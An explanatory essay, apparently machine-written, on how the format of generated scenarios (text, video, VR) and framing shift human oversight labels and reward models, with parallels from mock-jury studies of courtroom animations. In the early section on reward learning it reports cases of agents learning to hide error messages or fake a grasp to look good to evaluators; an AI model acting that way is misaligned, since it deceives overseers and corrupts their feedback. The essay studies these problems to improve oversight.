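# How the presentation of generated scenarios sways human judgments in AI oversight

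## What does it mean for presentation to sway a judgment?

Developers of AI systems often ask people to judge what a system has done or might do, and use the answers to train the system or decide whether to release it. These people usually see a prepared version of the behaviour, such as a paragraph, a diagram, a video clip or sometimes a virtual-reality scene, rather than the behaviour itself. Often a model has also generated the situation. Researchers in robotics, psychology and law have studied how much people's judgments depend on the presentation rather than the behaviour.

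Suppose a pedestrian steps out of a doorway into the path of a delivery robot on a pavement. The robot brakes and swerves, passing her at 40 centimetres without touching her. Three people have to label the robot's behaviour safe or unsafe. One reads a text summary in which the robot slows and steers around a pedestrian who has entered its path. Another sees a top-down diagram in which two lines bend past each other. The third watches a photorealistic video from the pedestrian's side. All three are judging the same near-collision, but few people would be surprised if the one who watched the video chose "unsafe" more readily.

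These three people are overseers, meaning people whose judgments developers use to train, test or approve an AI system. The label is the recorded judgment: a word such as "unsafe", a score, or a choice between two options. The near-collision is a generated scenario if a model produced it. The presentation format is everything about how the scenario appears that could change without changing the events, from camera height to typeface. Framing is the part of the format that covers the wording, the question and the surrounding context. "Nearly hit a woman" and "avoided a woman" are two framings of the same swerve. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, include the interface among the conditions under which a person gives feedback, along with the person's state (how tired, how well informed) and the state of the AI system.

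### Why the label should depend on the events

People are too slow to judge everything an AI system does in training, so developers use their labels to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge new behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes it in just those terms, as a predictor of human preferences. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the method to self-driving cars. Annotators watch two drives, A and B, and pick the one that was more ethically appropriate. The reward model gives each drive a total score R, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is

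P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices. The formula has a place for each drive and none for the screen on which the annotator watched it. If the camera angle moved the choice, training books the movement as a fact about the driving.

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected 4,427 runs of a robot moving around people, all but 182 of them simulated, partly because safety and ethics rule out staging dangerous runs with real pedestrians. They turned the runs into top-down videos and asked raters to place each on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Then they trained a network to predict the scores from positions, speeds, distances,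 collisions and a description of the task, without the video. Any effect of the overhead view on the raters is therefore wrongly attributed to those inputs. On runs held back from training, the network's scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.80, far better than any hand-written metric they tried. But the human scores for those runs also came from overhead videos, so the test could not have revealed an effect of the view.

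Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let s be what happened, G(s) how good it was by the overseer's values, and o what the overseer sees. The overseer forms a belief B about what happened from o, then judges the average value of events under that belief, written (B·G)(o). Ordinary training ignores this step and treats the label as a judgment of G(s). Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a fixed link from events to observations, such training favours whichever behaviour looks best to the overseer. In their example, a software agent installs drivers and can either let an error message appear or hide it. A person who takes a clean log as a sign of success prefers it, so the agent learns to hide errors.

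Presentation format affects the step from s to o. Changing the format changes the overseer's o and may also change their belief or label, but it doesn't change s.

### The format effect

The format effect is the change in judgments when the presentation format changes and the events do not:

format effect = P(label | events, format A) − P(label | events, format B).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 overseers who watch the video of the delivery robot label it unsafe, while 30 of 100 similar overseers who read the text summary label it unsafe. The format effect of video against text is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. A company that approves any behaviour most overseers call safe would approve this swerve if the overseers read the text and reject it if they watched the video. The figure applies only to this swerve, question and pair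 of formats. It could well be close to zero for a robot that passes the pedestrian at three metres, or one that knocks the pedestrian down.

Because the definition compares probabilities, one person answering differently on two occasions does not establish an effect, since people sometimes change their answers even when the presentation stays the same. The closest direct test is *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 people compared pairs of robot paths past a standing person. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, in top-down video and in first-person video. Between any two formats, a participant's choices agreed only 67 to 69 percent of the time. These figures are compatible with a large format effect or with none, because the experiment had no round in which people judged the same pairs twice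 in the same format. Someone who picks the path they prefer 81 percent of the time, whatever the format, would make the same choice twice about 69 percent of the time (0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69). To measure the effect of format, a labelling project would need repeated judgments in one format as a baseline.

Other evidence from the same experiment suggests that noise does not explain all of the disagreements. When a participant's choices differed between formats, the path chosen on a flat screen tended to be shorter and straighter than the one chosen in virtual reality, and sometimes closer to the person, though de Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. They also trained one reward model per format and used each to adjust a robot. The robot from the virtual-reality labels kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for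 the one from the top-down labels and 1.25 metres for a robot with no preference training. Some of the 13-centimetre gap between the two formats may also be noise, but it is in the direction we would expect from the disagreements.

Many comparisons of presentation formats find little difference in people's judgments, though a format can affect one judgment and not another. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people react to robots that offer gifts, cites earlier work in which people who watched videos of a robot and people who met it live agreed moderately to highly on how it should approach them. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports one experiment that found no significant difference in trust or engagement between virtual reality, screens and real encounters. It also reports another in which people let a robot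 come closer in reality than in virtual reality.

### Information and bias

A format effect can arise for a good reason. The text summary of the swerve gives no distance, but the video shows the robot passing within arm's reach. An overseer who calls the text safe and the video unsafe may have judged each sensibly on what it contained. In other cases, the format adds no relevant information but still changes the judgment, for example because the video has a grey sky and an ominous hum. The formula above gives the same number in both cases.

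Adding another group to the invented example helps separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of vividness. Suppose another 100 overseers read the text with "at a distance of 40 centimetres" added, and 50 of them answer "unsafe". Then the missing distance accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 might come from vividness, or from further facts that only the video carries, such as the robot's speed or the pedestrian's flinch. It would be premature to call the remainder bias before testing a text that includes those facts too.

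Framing researchers have argued over the same distinction for years. The traditional principle, description invariance, holds that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgment, so a treatment with "85% survival" should rate no better than one with "15% mortality". McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) reply in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without conveying the same information. Speakers tend to mention survival when a treatment does better than the usual one, so a listener who thinks well of the treatment after hearing "survival" is responding to real evidence. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, adds that people may not recognise two descriptions as equivalent, and that many apparent framing effects then break no rule of rationality. In the robot example, an overseer who reads "nearly hit"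 may reasonably infer that whoever wrote the summary thought the pass dangerous. If a language model wrote it, the wording may not be evidence of any such judgment.

Context can explicitly provide information that few people would want overseers to ignore. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attached a short description of the robot's job to each video. Their trained network scores a slow robot close to zero if it is fetching a fire extinguisher, and penalises a fast one if it is carrying samples of a deadly virus.

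Viewpoint is harder to classify. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation close to the delivery-robot example. In a virtual-reality headset, 24 people saw a robot pass a group of walkers, 0.95 metres from the nearest one, both from overhead and through that walker's eyes. They rated the robot as modestly more disturbing (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird) from the near first-person view, with scores on a seven-point scale of 2.80 against 2.39 for one path and 2.51 against 2.31 for another. Ratings of how sociable the robot seemed did not differ significantly between the two views. Both views show the gap between robot and walker, so on a strict reading the first-person view adds no fact about it. But it does show how 0.95 metres looks to the person being passed, which is arguably the most relevant information for judging comfort, though it may be irrelevant to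 judging collision risk.

### Why a difference does not show which format is right

We can't tell from the formula which format distorts judgment, because swapping A and B only changes the sign. Deciding that requires a standard from outside both formats, even when one is richer than the other.

In *VARP* (2025), an AI model rather than a person looked at images of two robot movements and judged which was better. On pairs that ended almost identically, it was right 68 percent of the time from pictures of the final position alone, and 84 percent of the time when the robot's path was sketched onto the picture. Because the true scores were known, we can tell that the fuller format led to better judgments here.

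The opposite can happen. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand because they believed it was holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A one-line log recording whether the fingers touched the ball would have served them better than the video.

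Often the standard itself is in dispute. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a trial with five volunteers in which, for some pairs of robot movements, most volunteers preferred the one with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Whether they were wrong depends on whether the developer wanted efficient movement or movement that people like to watch. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a judgment can be accurate or inaccurate only where there is a standard of accuracy, and that people's values are often too coarse to rank every pair of options. Those values may not settle whether a pass at 40 centimetres is unsafe. Until the developer defines "unsafe", two overseers could label the pass differently without either making a mistake.

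### The courtroom parallel

Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for much longer. The fact-finder, the juror or judge who decides what happened, did not see the events. The parties show them a constructed version, which is now sometimes a computer animation.

Feigenson and Spiesel (2010), in *Law on Display*, describe the trial of Robert Murtha, a police officer in Hartford, Connecticut, who shot at a driver fleeing in a stolen car. Murtha first claimed that the car had hit him. The prosecution had video from another police car showing that it had not, and that he had run after it, firing. Murtha's defence was that he had honestly and reasonably thought the car was coming at him. His lawyer showed the jury a display that began with the police video, then froze and turned into an animation. The view moved to just behind Murtha, with headlights glaring a few feet away. The prosecutor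 objected that the display was argumentative and inaccurate. The judge admitted it as a fair picture of what Murtha thought he saw, but gave a limiting instruction, which tells jurors how they may use an exhibit. They were to treat the display as an illustration of his testimony and not as a precise re-enactment. The jury acquitted him.

Nobody can say what the animation contributed to that verdict. The animation also changed the events as well as the format. Feigenson and Spiesel point out that the animated car pulls out at a sharper angle than the real one, which puts Murtha partly in front of it, where he never stood. Experiments with mock jurors, who decide a simulated case, can hold more of the details constant. In *Technology on trial*, 238 students read a transcript and received the defendant's testimony with an animation, with a still image or with no visual aid. The odds of acquittal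 were about five times higher with the animation, whether or not other testimony supported the story it showed.

In AI oversight, as in court, someone who did not see the events may have to judge them from a version that other people, or a model, constructed. The law distinguishes animations, which illustrate a witness's account, from simulations, which calculate what happened. A video made from a text prompt is roughly equivalent to an animation, and one made from a physics engine to a simulation.

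Lessons from the courtroom don't transfer easily to AI oversight. Murtha's jury heard a prosecutor attack the animation and could compare it with a police video. In the labelling projects described above, nobody argues for the other version, and the raters in the top-down robot study had only one view. Jurors also spend days on a single verdict, while an overseer may produce dozens of labels in an hour and a project may collect thousands. Collecting more labels helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with a shift that all overseers share. In the invented example, ten thousand overseers watching the video would still call the swerve unsafe about 60 percent of the time.

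The largest difference is probably who uses the judgment afterwards. A verdict settles one case, whereas a reward model extends the labels to situations no overseer saw, and an AI system then searches for behaviour that scores well under it, even if only because of how the behaviour looks. A judge can tell jurors to use an animation for one purpose and disregard it for another, though they may not manage it. A reward model trained in the ordinary way receives the labels without any such instruction. Lang and Forré's proposal comes closest to supplying one. They would model what the overseer believed had happened and apply the label to that, so praise for a grasp the robot hand never made would still count in favour of grasping. This requires a usable model of what overseers believe when they watch a given video, and their work on this is so far theoretical.

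## How do generated scenarios come before the people who oversee AI?

Developers generate scenarios mostly because they need people to judge behaviour that is too dangerous to stage or too rare to record often. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to drive off a cliff to learn not to, because the system driving it learns only from its own experience. Waymo (2026), whose self-driving cars have covered nearly 200 million miles, still generates scenes of tornadoes, trucks facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road, because such events are almost impossible to record in quantity. Even harmless tests take up people's time. According to *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), someone has to reset the scene for each trial of a real robot, watch the attempt and write down whether it worked.

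### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which several later methods build on. The researchers tried it on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, steering a point across a flat map to a goal while avoiding a trap, and driving a car in a simple top-down racing game.

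The algorithm starts by learning which courses of events are plausible. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. In the racing game each state is an image of 64 by 64 pixels. From recordings of a car driving at random, a generative model learns which images are likely at the start and which image tends to follow a given image and action. Multiplying these probabilities gives the plausibility of a whole trajectory:

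p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

A clip of the car drifting onto the grass gets a fairly high value, while a clip of it jumping across the track gets a value near zero.

Next the algorithm searches for a trajectory that is worth showing to a person. It does this with four different aims, and a score J measures how well a trajectory serves each one:

- Uncertainty. The reward model is really a group of four small networks, and J is high where they disagree. In the racing game this produced clips of the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down.
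- High predicted reward. These clips can expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good. They showed the car driving along the road and taking a bend.
- Low predicted reward. These clips bring up unsafe states, which recordings seldom contain. The car left the road as quickly as possible.
- Novelty. J is high for trajectories far from any that already have labels. The car stood still, because it was moving in most of the earlier clips.

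The person then labels each step of the clip "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". Developers assign a number to each label, and the predicted reward is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the reward model gives each label. In the racing game, "good" was worth 10, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −1. If the reward model gives a step a 50 percent chance of "good" and a 20 percent chance of "unsafe", its predicted reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8. In the map task the numbers were 1, 0 and −10, and the same probabilities would give −1.5. The effect of an "unsafe" label therefore depends heavily on the numbers developers choose, which the person labeling the clip never sees.

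The algorithm then retrains the reward model on the new labels and searches again, repeating both steps until the person is satisfied with the clips. Each new batch therefore depends on the labels the person gave to earlier ones. On the map, the finished reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent (the system that acts on its predictions) never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real trajectories failed 75 percent of the time.

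### The realism dial

To choose a clip, the search maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

The number λ sets how heavily realism counts. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so a high λ penalises implausible clips. Suppose the search aims for low predicted reward and compares two clips of the delivery robot, scored here with invented numbers. In the first, the robot rolls into the pedestrian's shin (J = 1, log p = −2). In the second, it passes through a wall and lands on her (J = 3, log p = −12). With λ = 0, the second clip wins by 3 to 1. The clips tie at λ = 0.2, and at λ = 0.5 the first wins by 0 to −3.

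Reddy and colleagues found that the best setting for realism, λ, differed by task. An intermediate value worked best for digits, zero for the map, and full realism (λ = ∞) for the racing game. In practice, full realism means that the learned model has to produce every state from the one before. We can learn little from the map result, because the researchers tested only the two extremes and had set up the task to check that zero would work best. Each map query was a single step from a corner far from the trap, so only an impossible leap could land in it. The racing clips were incomprehensible even at high λ without extra restrictions, so the researchers began each clip with a real frame and limited how far the later frames could stray from the model's predictions.

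The paper gives two reasons why realistic clips may have worked better in the racing game. The training and test tracks were alike, so strange clips had less to teach, and people can find strange clips hard to interpret. The second reason is plausible, but these experiments can't support it, because simulated users supplied every label. For the map and the racing game, a program applied the true reward function, and for the digits, a classifier trained on the labelled data gave the answers. These programs don't react to a crash as a person might, so the experiments could not have shown a format effect, however large it might be in people.

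Even with human labellers, the sweep would not have isolated a format effect, because changing λ changes what happens in the clip as well as how it looks. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a maze that teleports through a wall. A person may well prefer that clip, since the agent reaches the goal sooner. That preference would be reasonable, but the event is impossible, and better picture quality would not fix that. The proposed remedy is to ask people instead whether the movement is physically plausible, and to use their answers to correct the simulator.

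Some researchers use implausible scenarios on purpose. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) represents an imagined trajectory as a set of values for a few features, drawn at random from their possible ranges. Many of these trajectories are physically impossible, but preferences between them can still be useful for learning a reward function. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, on the guess that this makes them easier to compare.

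### What human labellers saw

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. Their agent had to eat green apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in a second version, without touching two red blocks. They trained a simulator on recordings of twenty contractors exploring the arena for eight hours each. One contractor then labelled 500 clips of random movement in eight hours. In a second round, one contractor spent two hours labelling 200 clips that the algorithm had selected for high or low predicted reward.

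The labellers watched first-person video of 96 by 72 pixels in clips of 50 frames. They used the mouse to draw a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. Moving the cursor played the video forwards or backwards, so they controlled the playback speed, and each clip took them about 90 seconds. They were told to draw the curve at 0 when no apple was in view and raise it to 10 when the agent was very close to one. As soon as the agent came too near the edge or a block, the curve had to drop straight to −10.

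The simulator used by Rahtz and colleagues could show a gate opening when the agent stepped on a switch. But apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks, which were hazards, were missing from the first frame, the simulator put them in arbitrary places. The researchers therefore chose starting positions that made the blocks more likely to be in view.

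Rahtz and colleagues also had to tell labellers what to do with poor-quality clips. Labellers were told to put the curve at 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow, and to count an apple as absent if it was only partly visible and they weren't sure of it. But 0 was also the label for a harmless view of a wall, so an agent about to fall off the edge would get −10 in a sharp clip and 0 in a badly blurred one. In cases like this, the instructions themselves create a format effect. Rahtz and colleagues did not compare formats, so we don't know how large it was. They report that poor picture quality lowered the quality of the feedback, and in particular made distances to apples harder to judge consistently.

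The labels were still good enough to be useful. In the environment with a cliff edge, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional training. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventionally trained agent ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. The strict instructions may have helped. Labellers mostly estimated distances and did not have to decide for themselves what counted as dangerous, so I expect the mood of a clip had little influence on them. Mood could influence labellers much more if they had to judge whether a robot "behaved safely".

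Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to the racing game with human labellers in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. In their tests, ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute one clip, or about four hours for 75. They instead had a person drive inside the learned simulator for about five minutes in total, sometimes going off the road on purpose. A labeller then compared pairs of clips from these drives, saying whether each was safe and, if both were, which was better. The researchers rejected simulated users because the game's true reward function does not correspond to the frames that a learned simulator produces. If that is right, it also casts some doubt on the labels behind the racing result in the λ sweep.

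They came close to testing picture quality when they rebuilt the simulator from 25 recorded drives instead of 600, which left it barely able to reproduce a bend, and collected new clips and labels. The car drove worse, but less so than they had expected. Because the car also used the simulator to plan its route, we can't tell how much of the decline came from people labelling poorer clips. In another test, they changed the colours of the finished game. Recolouring only the grass or only the road did little harm, but recolouring both caused a large drop in performance, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

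### Video models as test tracks

Rendering means turning a description of events into something visible, which requires choices of viewpoint, speed, colour and detail. In the games above, a programmer made most of these choices before anyone trained a simulator. More recent world models (learned simulators that predict what follows an action) can produce photorealistic video, and they determine many more of these features. Developers use these models to test policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions.

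*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind adapted its video generator, Veo 2, for a two-armed robot. Given a picture of the scene and a series of arm positions, the simulator generates the frames that should follow, in four views at once: from above, from the side and from each wrist. People watched eight-second clips and marked each as a success or a failure. The team compared eight versions of the robot's policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions against real trials. They ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole project.

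The generated clips ranked the policies accurately, but success rates were lower in the clips than in reality. The clips are therefore good enough for choosing between two policies, but not for deciding whether one is reliable enough to release, which depends on the actual rate.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. Veo may generate failures that would not have happened. It has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one clip a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is interacting with another. Or people may judge generated clips more harshly than real footage of the same events, which would be a format effect. The comparison with real trials can't distinguish between these explanations. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, also describes the opposite error, in which a task succeeds in a generated clip although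 the real robot would have failed.

The team also used AI to alter the scenes. They used an image editor to change the overhead picture, for example by adding a pink brush for the robot to pick up. A version of Veo then filled in the other three views, including the one from the left wrist, without anyone specifying how the brush should look in them. The simulator still predicted fairly well which kinds of change would cause trouble for a policy, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

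Other edited scenes tested safety. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team reproduced both failures with real props. A language model had filtered these scenarios so that each contained a hazard and some ambiguity about what the robot should do. Anyone who reviews such a set sees danger far more often than they would in ordinary use.

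Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to estimate depth. The company describes it as a way to prepare its driving software and doesn't mention human judges. Engineers can set the road layout, the behaviour of other vehicles, the weather and the time of day. But a short prompt for a tornado doesn't specify how close it is or how dark the sky is, so the model fills in those details. If a person labelled the car's response, each detail could affect the label, and some should, since a closer tornado is more dangerous.

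Increasingly, people judge only a sample of the clips and another model judges the rest. For *GigaWorld-1* (2026), annotators scored generated clips on a four-level scale, and a vision-language model (which processes images and text) learned to reproduce their scores. On more than 5,000 videos, the model matched the human score 88 percent of the time and was within one level 99 percent of the time. According to *No Free Checker*, the score by design combines the robot's success with the fidelity of the video. A robot that completes its task in a poor video could therefore get the same score as one that fumbles it in a good video, and a model trained to reproduce the scores would do the same.

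Other teams try to separate the robot's mistakes from the simulator's. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a robot that picks up the right object, which then vanishes because of a simulator error. A pass-or-fail score would count this against the robot. The RoboWorld judge, also a vision-language model, instead gives up to five points for progress. It checks for simulator errors only in the wrist view, where they tend to show, and assesses progress only in the outside views. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), the model that scores the clips is instructed to penalise three faults: objects that move without proper contact, objects that keep moving towards the goal after the gripper has let go, and sudden jumps to the finished state. People who score generated clips also need rules for these cases. Without them, one person may blame the robot for a vanished object while another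 excuses it.

A simulator's good agreement with real trials may not last, either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. The survey also describes OmniDreams, a hybrid driving system that generates the car's sensor data but leaves traffic and physics to a separate simulator. This division is attractive for measuring format effects because a developer could in principle keep a near miss exactly the same and change only how it looks. A new prompt to a pure video model may change the near miss too.

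### Scenarios written by language models

Language models now also write scenarios for people to judge. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a safety test called ASIMOV-2.0 from records of injuries treated at about 100 US hospitals. In one record, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turns such a record into a short scenario and adds an action an AI system might take, such as alerting the grandmother. Five people read the result and choose the most likely injury, its severity, the effect of the action and the severity of the injury afterwards. Their answers become the answer key for testing AI models.

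The raters see the hospital's case only through Gemini's wording. Gemini is instructed to be concise and include relevant details about the people involved, but it largely determines which details are relevant. For another part of the test, Gemini writes prompts for the video generator Veo 3, which produces clips of five to ten seconds in which a safe situation turns unsafe. Five raters then mark, among other things, the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. If the pill case became a video, the prompt might mention the boy, the pill and the grandmother. Veo would have to fill in anything the prompt left out, such as the camera height, the lighting and how long the boy holds the pill before putting it in his mouth. How long he holds it could directly change which moment the raters mark.

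Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much, as well as videos that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. This left 319 written scenarios and 287 videos. The filter probably makes the answer key more reliable, but it also tends to remove borderline cases, which would be the most useful for studying the effect of format. The raters' agreement doesn't show that format had no influence, because all five saw the same version. The AI models in the study did worse at recognising risks in the videos than in the texts, by 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Jindal and colleagues did not make this comparison for people.

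The third part of the test uses generated still images. For example, a robot might have a rule against lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and raters check whether the picture contains any object that would break it. Someone could weigh a real box shown in a photograph, but a generated box has no weight, so raters can only judge whether it looks too heavy. They might have answered differently if the image generator had drawn the box with thinner cardboard or put a smaller person next to it, and nobody could check which answer was right.

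## Do computer animations change what mock jurors decide, and why?

Researchers who stage mock trials can check some judgments that raters of generated pictures have no way to check. They write a physical fact into the evidence, show some participants an animation, and see whether participants' decisions still fit the fact.

### Animations that contradict the evidence

*Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), by Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn, was one of the earliest experiments on whether computer animations change what mock jurors decide. A man had died in a fall from a building, and the mock jurors had to decide whether he had slipped or jumped. Some learned that his body lay 5 to 10 feet from the building, others that it lay 20 to 25 feet away. The distance matters because a falling person keeps the sideways speed he had at the edge. If the roof is 50 feet up, the fall lasts about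 1.8 seconds, and a man who slips while walking slowly, at 4 feet per second, lands about 7 feet out. To land 20 feet out, he has to leave the roof at a running speed of more than 11 feet per second.

The jurors received the testimony about distance either orally or with an animation. A neutral animation of the fall brought their judgments closer to the physical evidence. When each side animated its own theory, jurors contradicted the physical evidence more often. Norris (2012), in *Computer-generated exhibits on trial*, reports that a significant number came to believe a man who had slipped could land 20 to 25 feet away. People are poor "intuitive physicists", as he puts it, and the animation showed them a fall that could hardly happen. Video models sometimes get motion and contact wrong too, so an overseer watching a generated clip could make the same mistake.

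In *Technology on trial*, Emma Rempel and Tara Burke had students read the testimony of eight witnesses in a second-degree murder trial. The other key testimony supported the defendant for some students and contradicted him for others. Rempel and Burke predicted that an animation of the defendant's account would raise acquittals in both groups, and it did, even though the contradictory testimony gave jurors good reason to doubt him. The animation made the odds of acquittal about five times as high, which doesn't mean five times as many acquittals. If 30 percent of jurors would have acquitted without the animation, an invented figure, the higher odds would bring the share to about 68 percent, which is still a very large change.

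Meyer (1999), in *A study of the persuasiveness of animation*, got a different result. Participants read a transcript about a woman who had shot her husband, either on purpose or while the couple wrestled over the gun. They then watched an animation, looked at stills taken from it, or saw no images. The prosecution's images matched the bullet's path through the man's body, and the defence's images contradicted it. The prosecution's animation made participants more confident that the woman had meant to kill, but the stills had no significant effect, and neither did the defence's animation.

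Meyer's participants may have noticed that the defence animation didn't fit the bullet's path, or they may have found an accidental shooting hard to believe. We can't tell which, because all the images that contradicted the evidence came from the defence. Meyer concludes that motion is what makes an accurate animation persuasive. That conclusion needs a direct comparison of animation with stills, because a change can be statistically significant in one group and just miss significance in another even when the two groups hardly differ.

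### Car accidents and a plane crash

A much larger experiment, reported in *Seeing is believing; or is it?* (Bennett, Leibman and Fetter, 1999), found no effect. It was based on a real accident in Indiana, where a 16-year-old girl pulled out of a side road and a food company's delivery truck hit her car, leaving her with massive brain injuries. Her lawyer had shown the jury computer simulations, and after interviewing jurors he was convinced that the simulations had been decisive. Bennett and colleagues obtained the same simulations and built a four-hour videotaped trial around them.

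The tape included seven simulations lasting about two minutes in total. They showed the crash from above, again in slow motion, and then from the driver's position. They also showed a scenario in which the truck kept to 40 miles per hour, the speed on a warning sign, and missed the car by about 62 feet. In the other version of the trial, the same expert gave the same conclusions aloud, with an aerial photograph and a chart. Both sets of jurors heard nearly the same facts, so this is a fairly clean test of format.

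Bennett and colleagues recruited 525 students and grouped them into 83 juries, which deliberated for up to two hours. Each jury divided the fault among the company, the girl and the State of Indiana, which was responsible for the dangerous junction. Juries that had seen the simulations gave the company 17.2 percent of the fault on average, and juries that had not gave it 21.2 percent. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and it went against the side that had shown the simulations. Total damages averaged $3.64 million with the simulations and $3.32 million without, a difference that chance could also explain.

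Evidence later in the trial might have weakened the simulations' effect, so Bennett and colleagues ran a second study. They stopped the tape right after the expert's testimony, and 104 students decided on their own. Those who had seen the simulations assigned the company 43.2 percent of the fault, and the others assigned it 39.1 percent, a difference that was also not significant. Viewers generally agreed that the simulation was high-quality evidence, so poor quality doesn't explain the result.

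A result that is not significant does not rule out an effect. We can work out the range of effects that fit the data (the 95 percent confidence interval) from the averages and spreads that Bennett and colleagues published. In the first study, it runs from 12 points less fault for the company to 4 points more, so a large effect in the girl's favour is unlikely. In the second, it runs from 6 points less to 14 points more, and 14 points would be worth nearly half a million dollars on damages of $3.5 million.

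The jurors' own reports were a poor guide to whether the simulations had swayed them. In the first study, 38 percent of the jurors who saw the simulations agreed that these had led them to blame the company more, but their juries blamed it no more than the other juries did. Overseers in a labelling project could give equally misleading answers if asked whether a video had swayed them.

In *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)* (2006), Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson compared animations with diagrams in two kinds of case. The animation changed judgments about a plane crash but not about a car accident. The car accident finding agrees with Bennett and colleagues' result, and the plane crash finding shows that animation can matter in an accident case.

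### Memory

An animation might affect a later decision by being easier to remember. *Animating justice?* (Norris, 2010) summarises a 1999 experiment by Linda Morell that tested memory. Four groups saw an expert testify with visual aids, diagrams, an animation, or both diagrams and an animation. Two weeks later, the two groups that had seen the animation recalled the material best.

Lawyers often quote more dramatic figures, according to which people supposedly retain, after three days, 10 percent of what they heard, 20 percent of what they saw and 65 percent of what they both saw and heard. Bennett and colleagues and Norris both repeat these figures but take them from law-journal articles rather than the original research, so the figures deserve some caution.

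Better recall doesn't necessarily change a verdict. Bennett's mock jurors decided within hours, which left little time for a memory advantage to develop. Even in a long trial, a juror who remembers a point can remind the others. Memory probably matters even less for an overseer who labels a clip immediately after watching it.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias can affect legal decisions even without an animation. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment about whether a city should pay for attendants over the winter as a precaution against a flood. Of the people who didn't know whether a flood would happen, 24 percent said it should. Of those who judged the decision after the flood, 56.9 percent said it should have.

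To measure the bias, researchers compare two groups:

hindsight bias = average estimate by people who know the outcome − average estimate by people who don't.

Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, tested whether animation makes this difference larger. Some of their 117 undergraduates watched animations that a company had prepared for real court cases, while a comparison group read about the same events in text with diagrams. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* describes two of the animations, both seen from above. In a 19-second animation, a car pulls out to pass an 18-wheeler on a two-lane road and collides with an oncoming truck. In an 11-second one, a semi-trailer avoids a slow vehicle turning into its path and collides with an oncoming bus.

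Within each format, some participants saw only normal traffic, some saw the driver's error but not the accident, and some saw everything. Those who had seen the accident had to answer as if they had not. Everyone then estimated the likelihood of several outcomes, from no accident to the serious accident that had occurred.

Text and animation both produced hindsight bias, but the bias was more than twice as large with animation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who don't know the outcome put the chance of a crash at 30 percent in either format. If people who do know the outcome say 40 percent after reading the text and 52 percent after watching the animation, the bias is 10 points with text and 22 with animation. The 12-point difference is due to the format.

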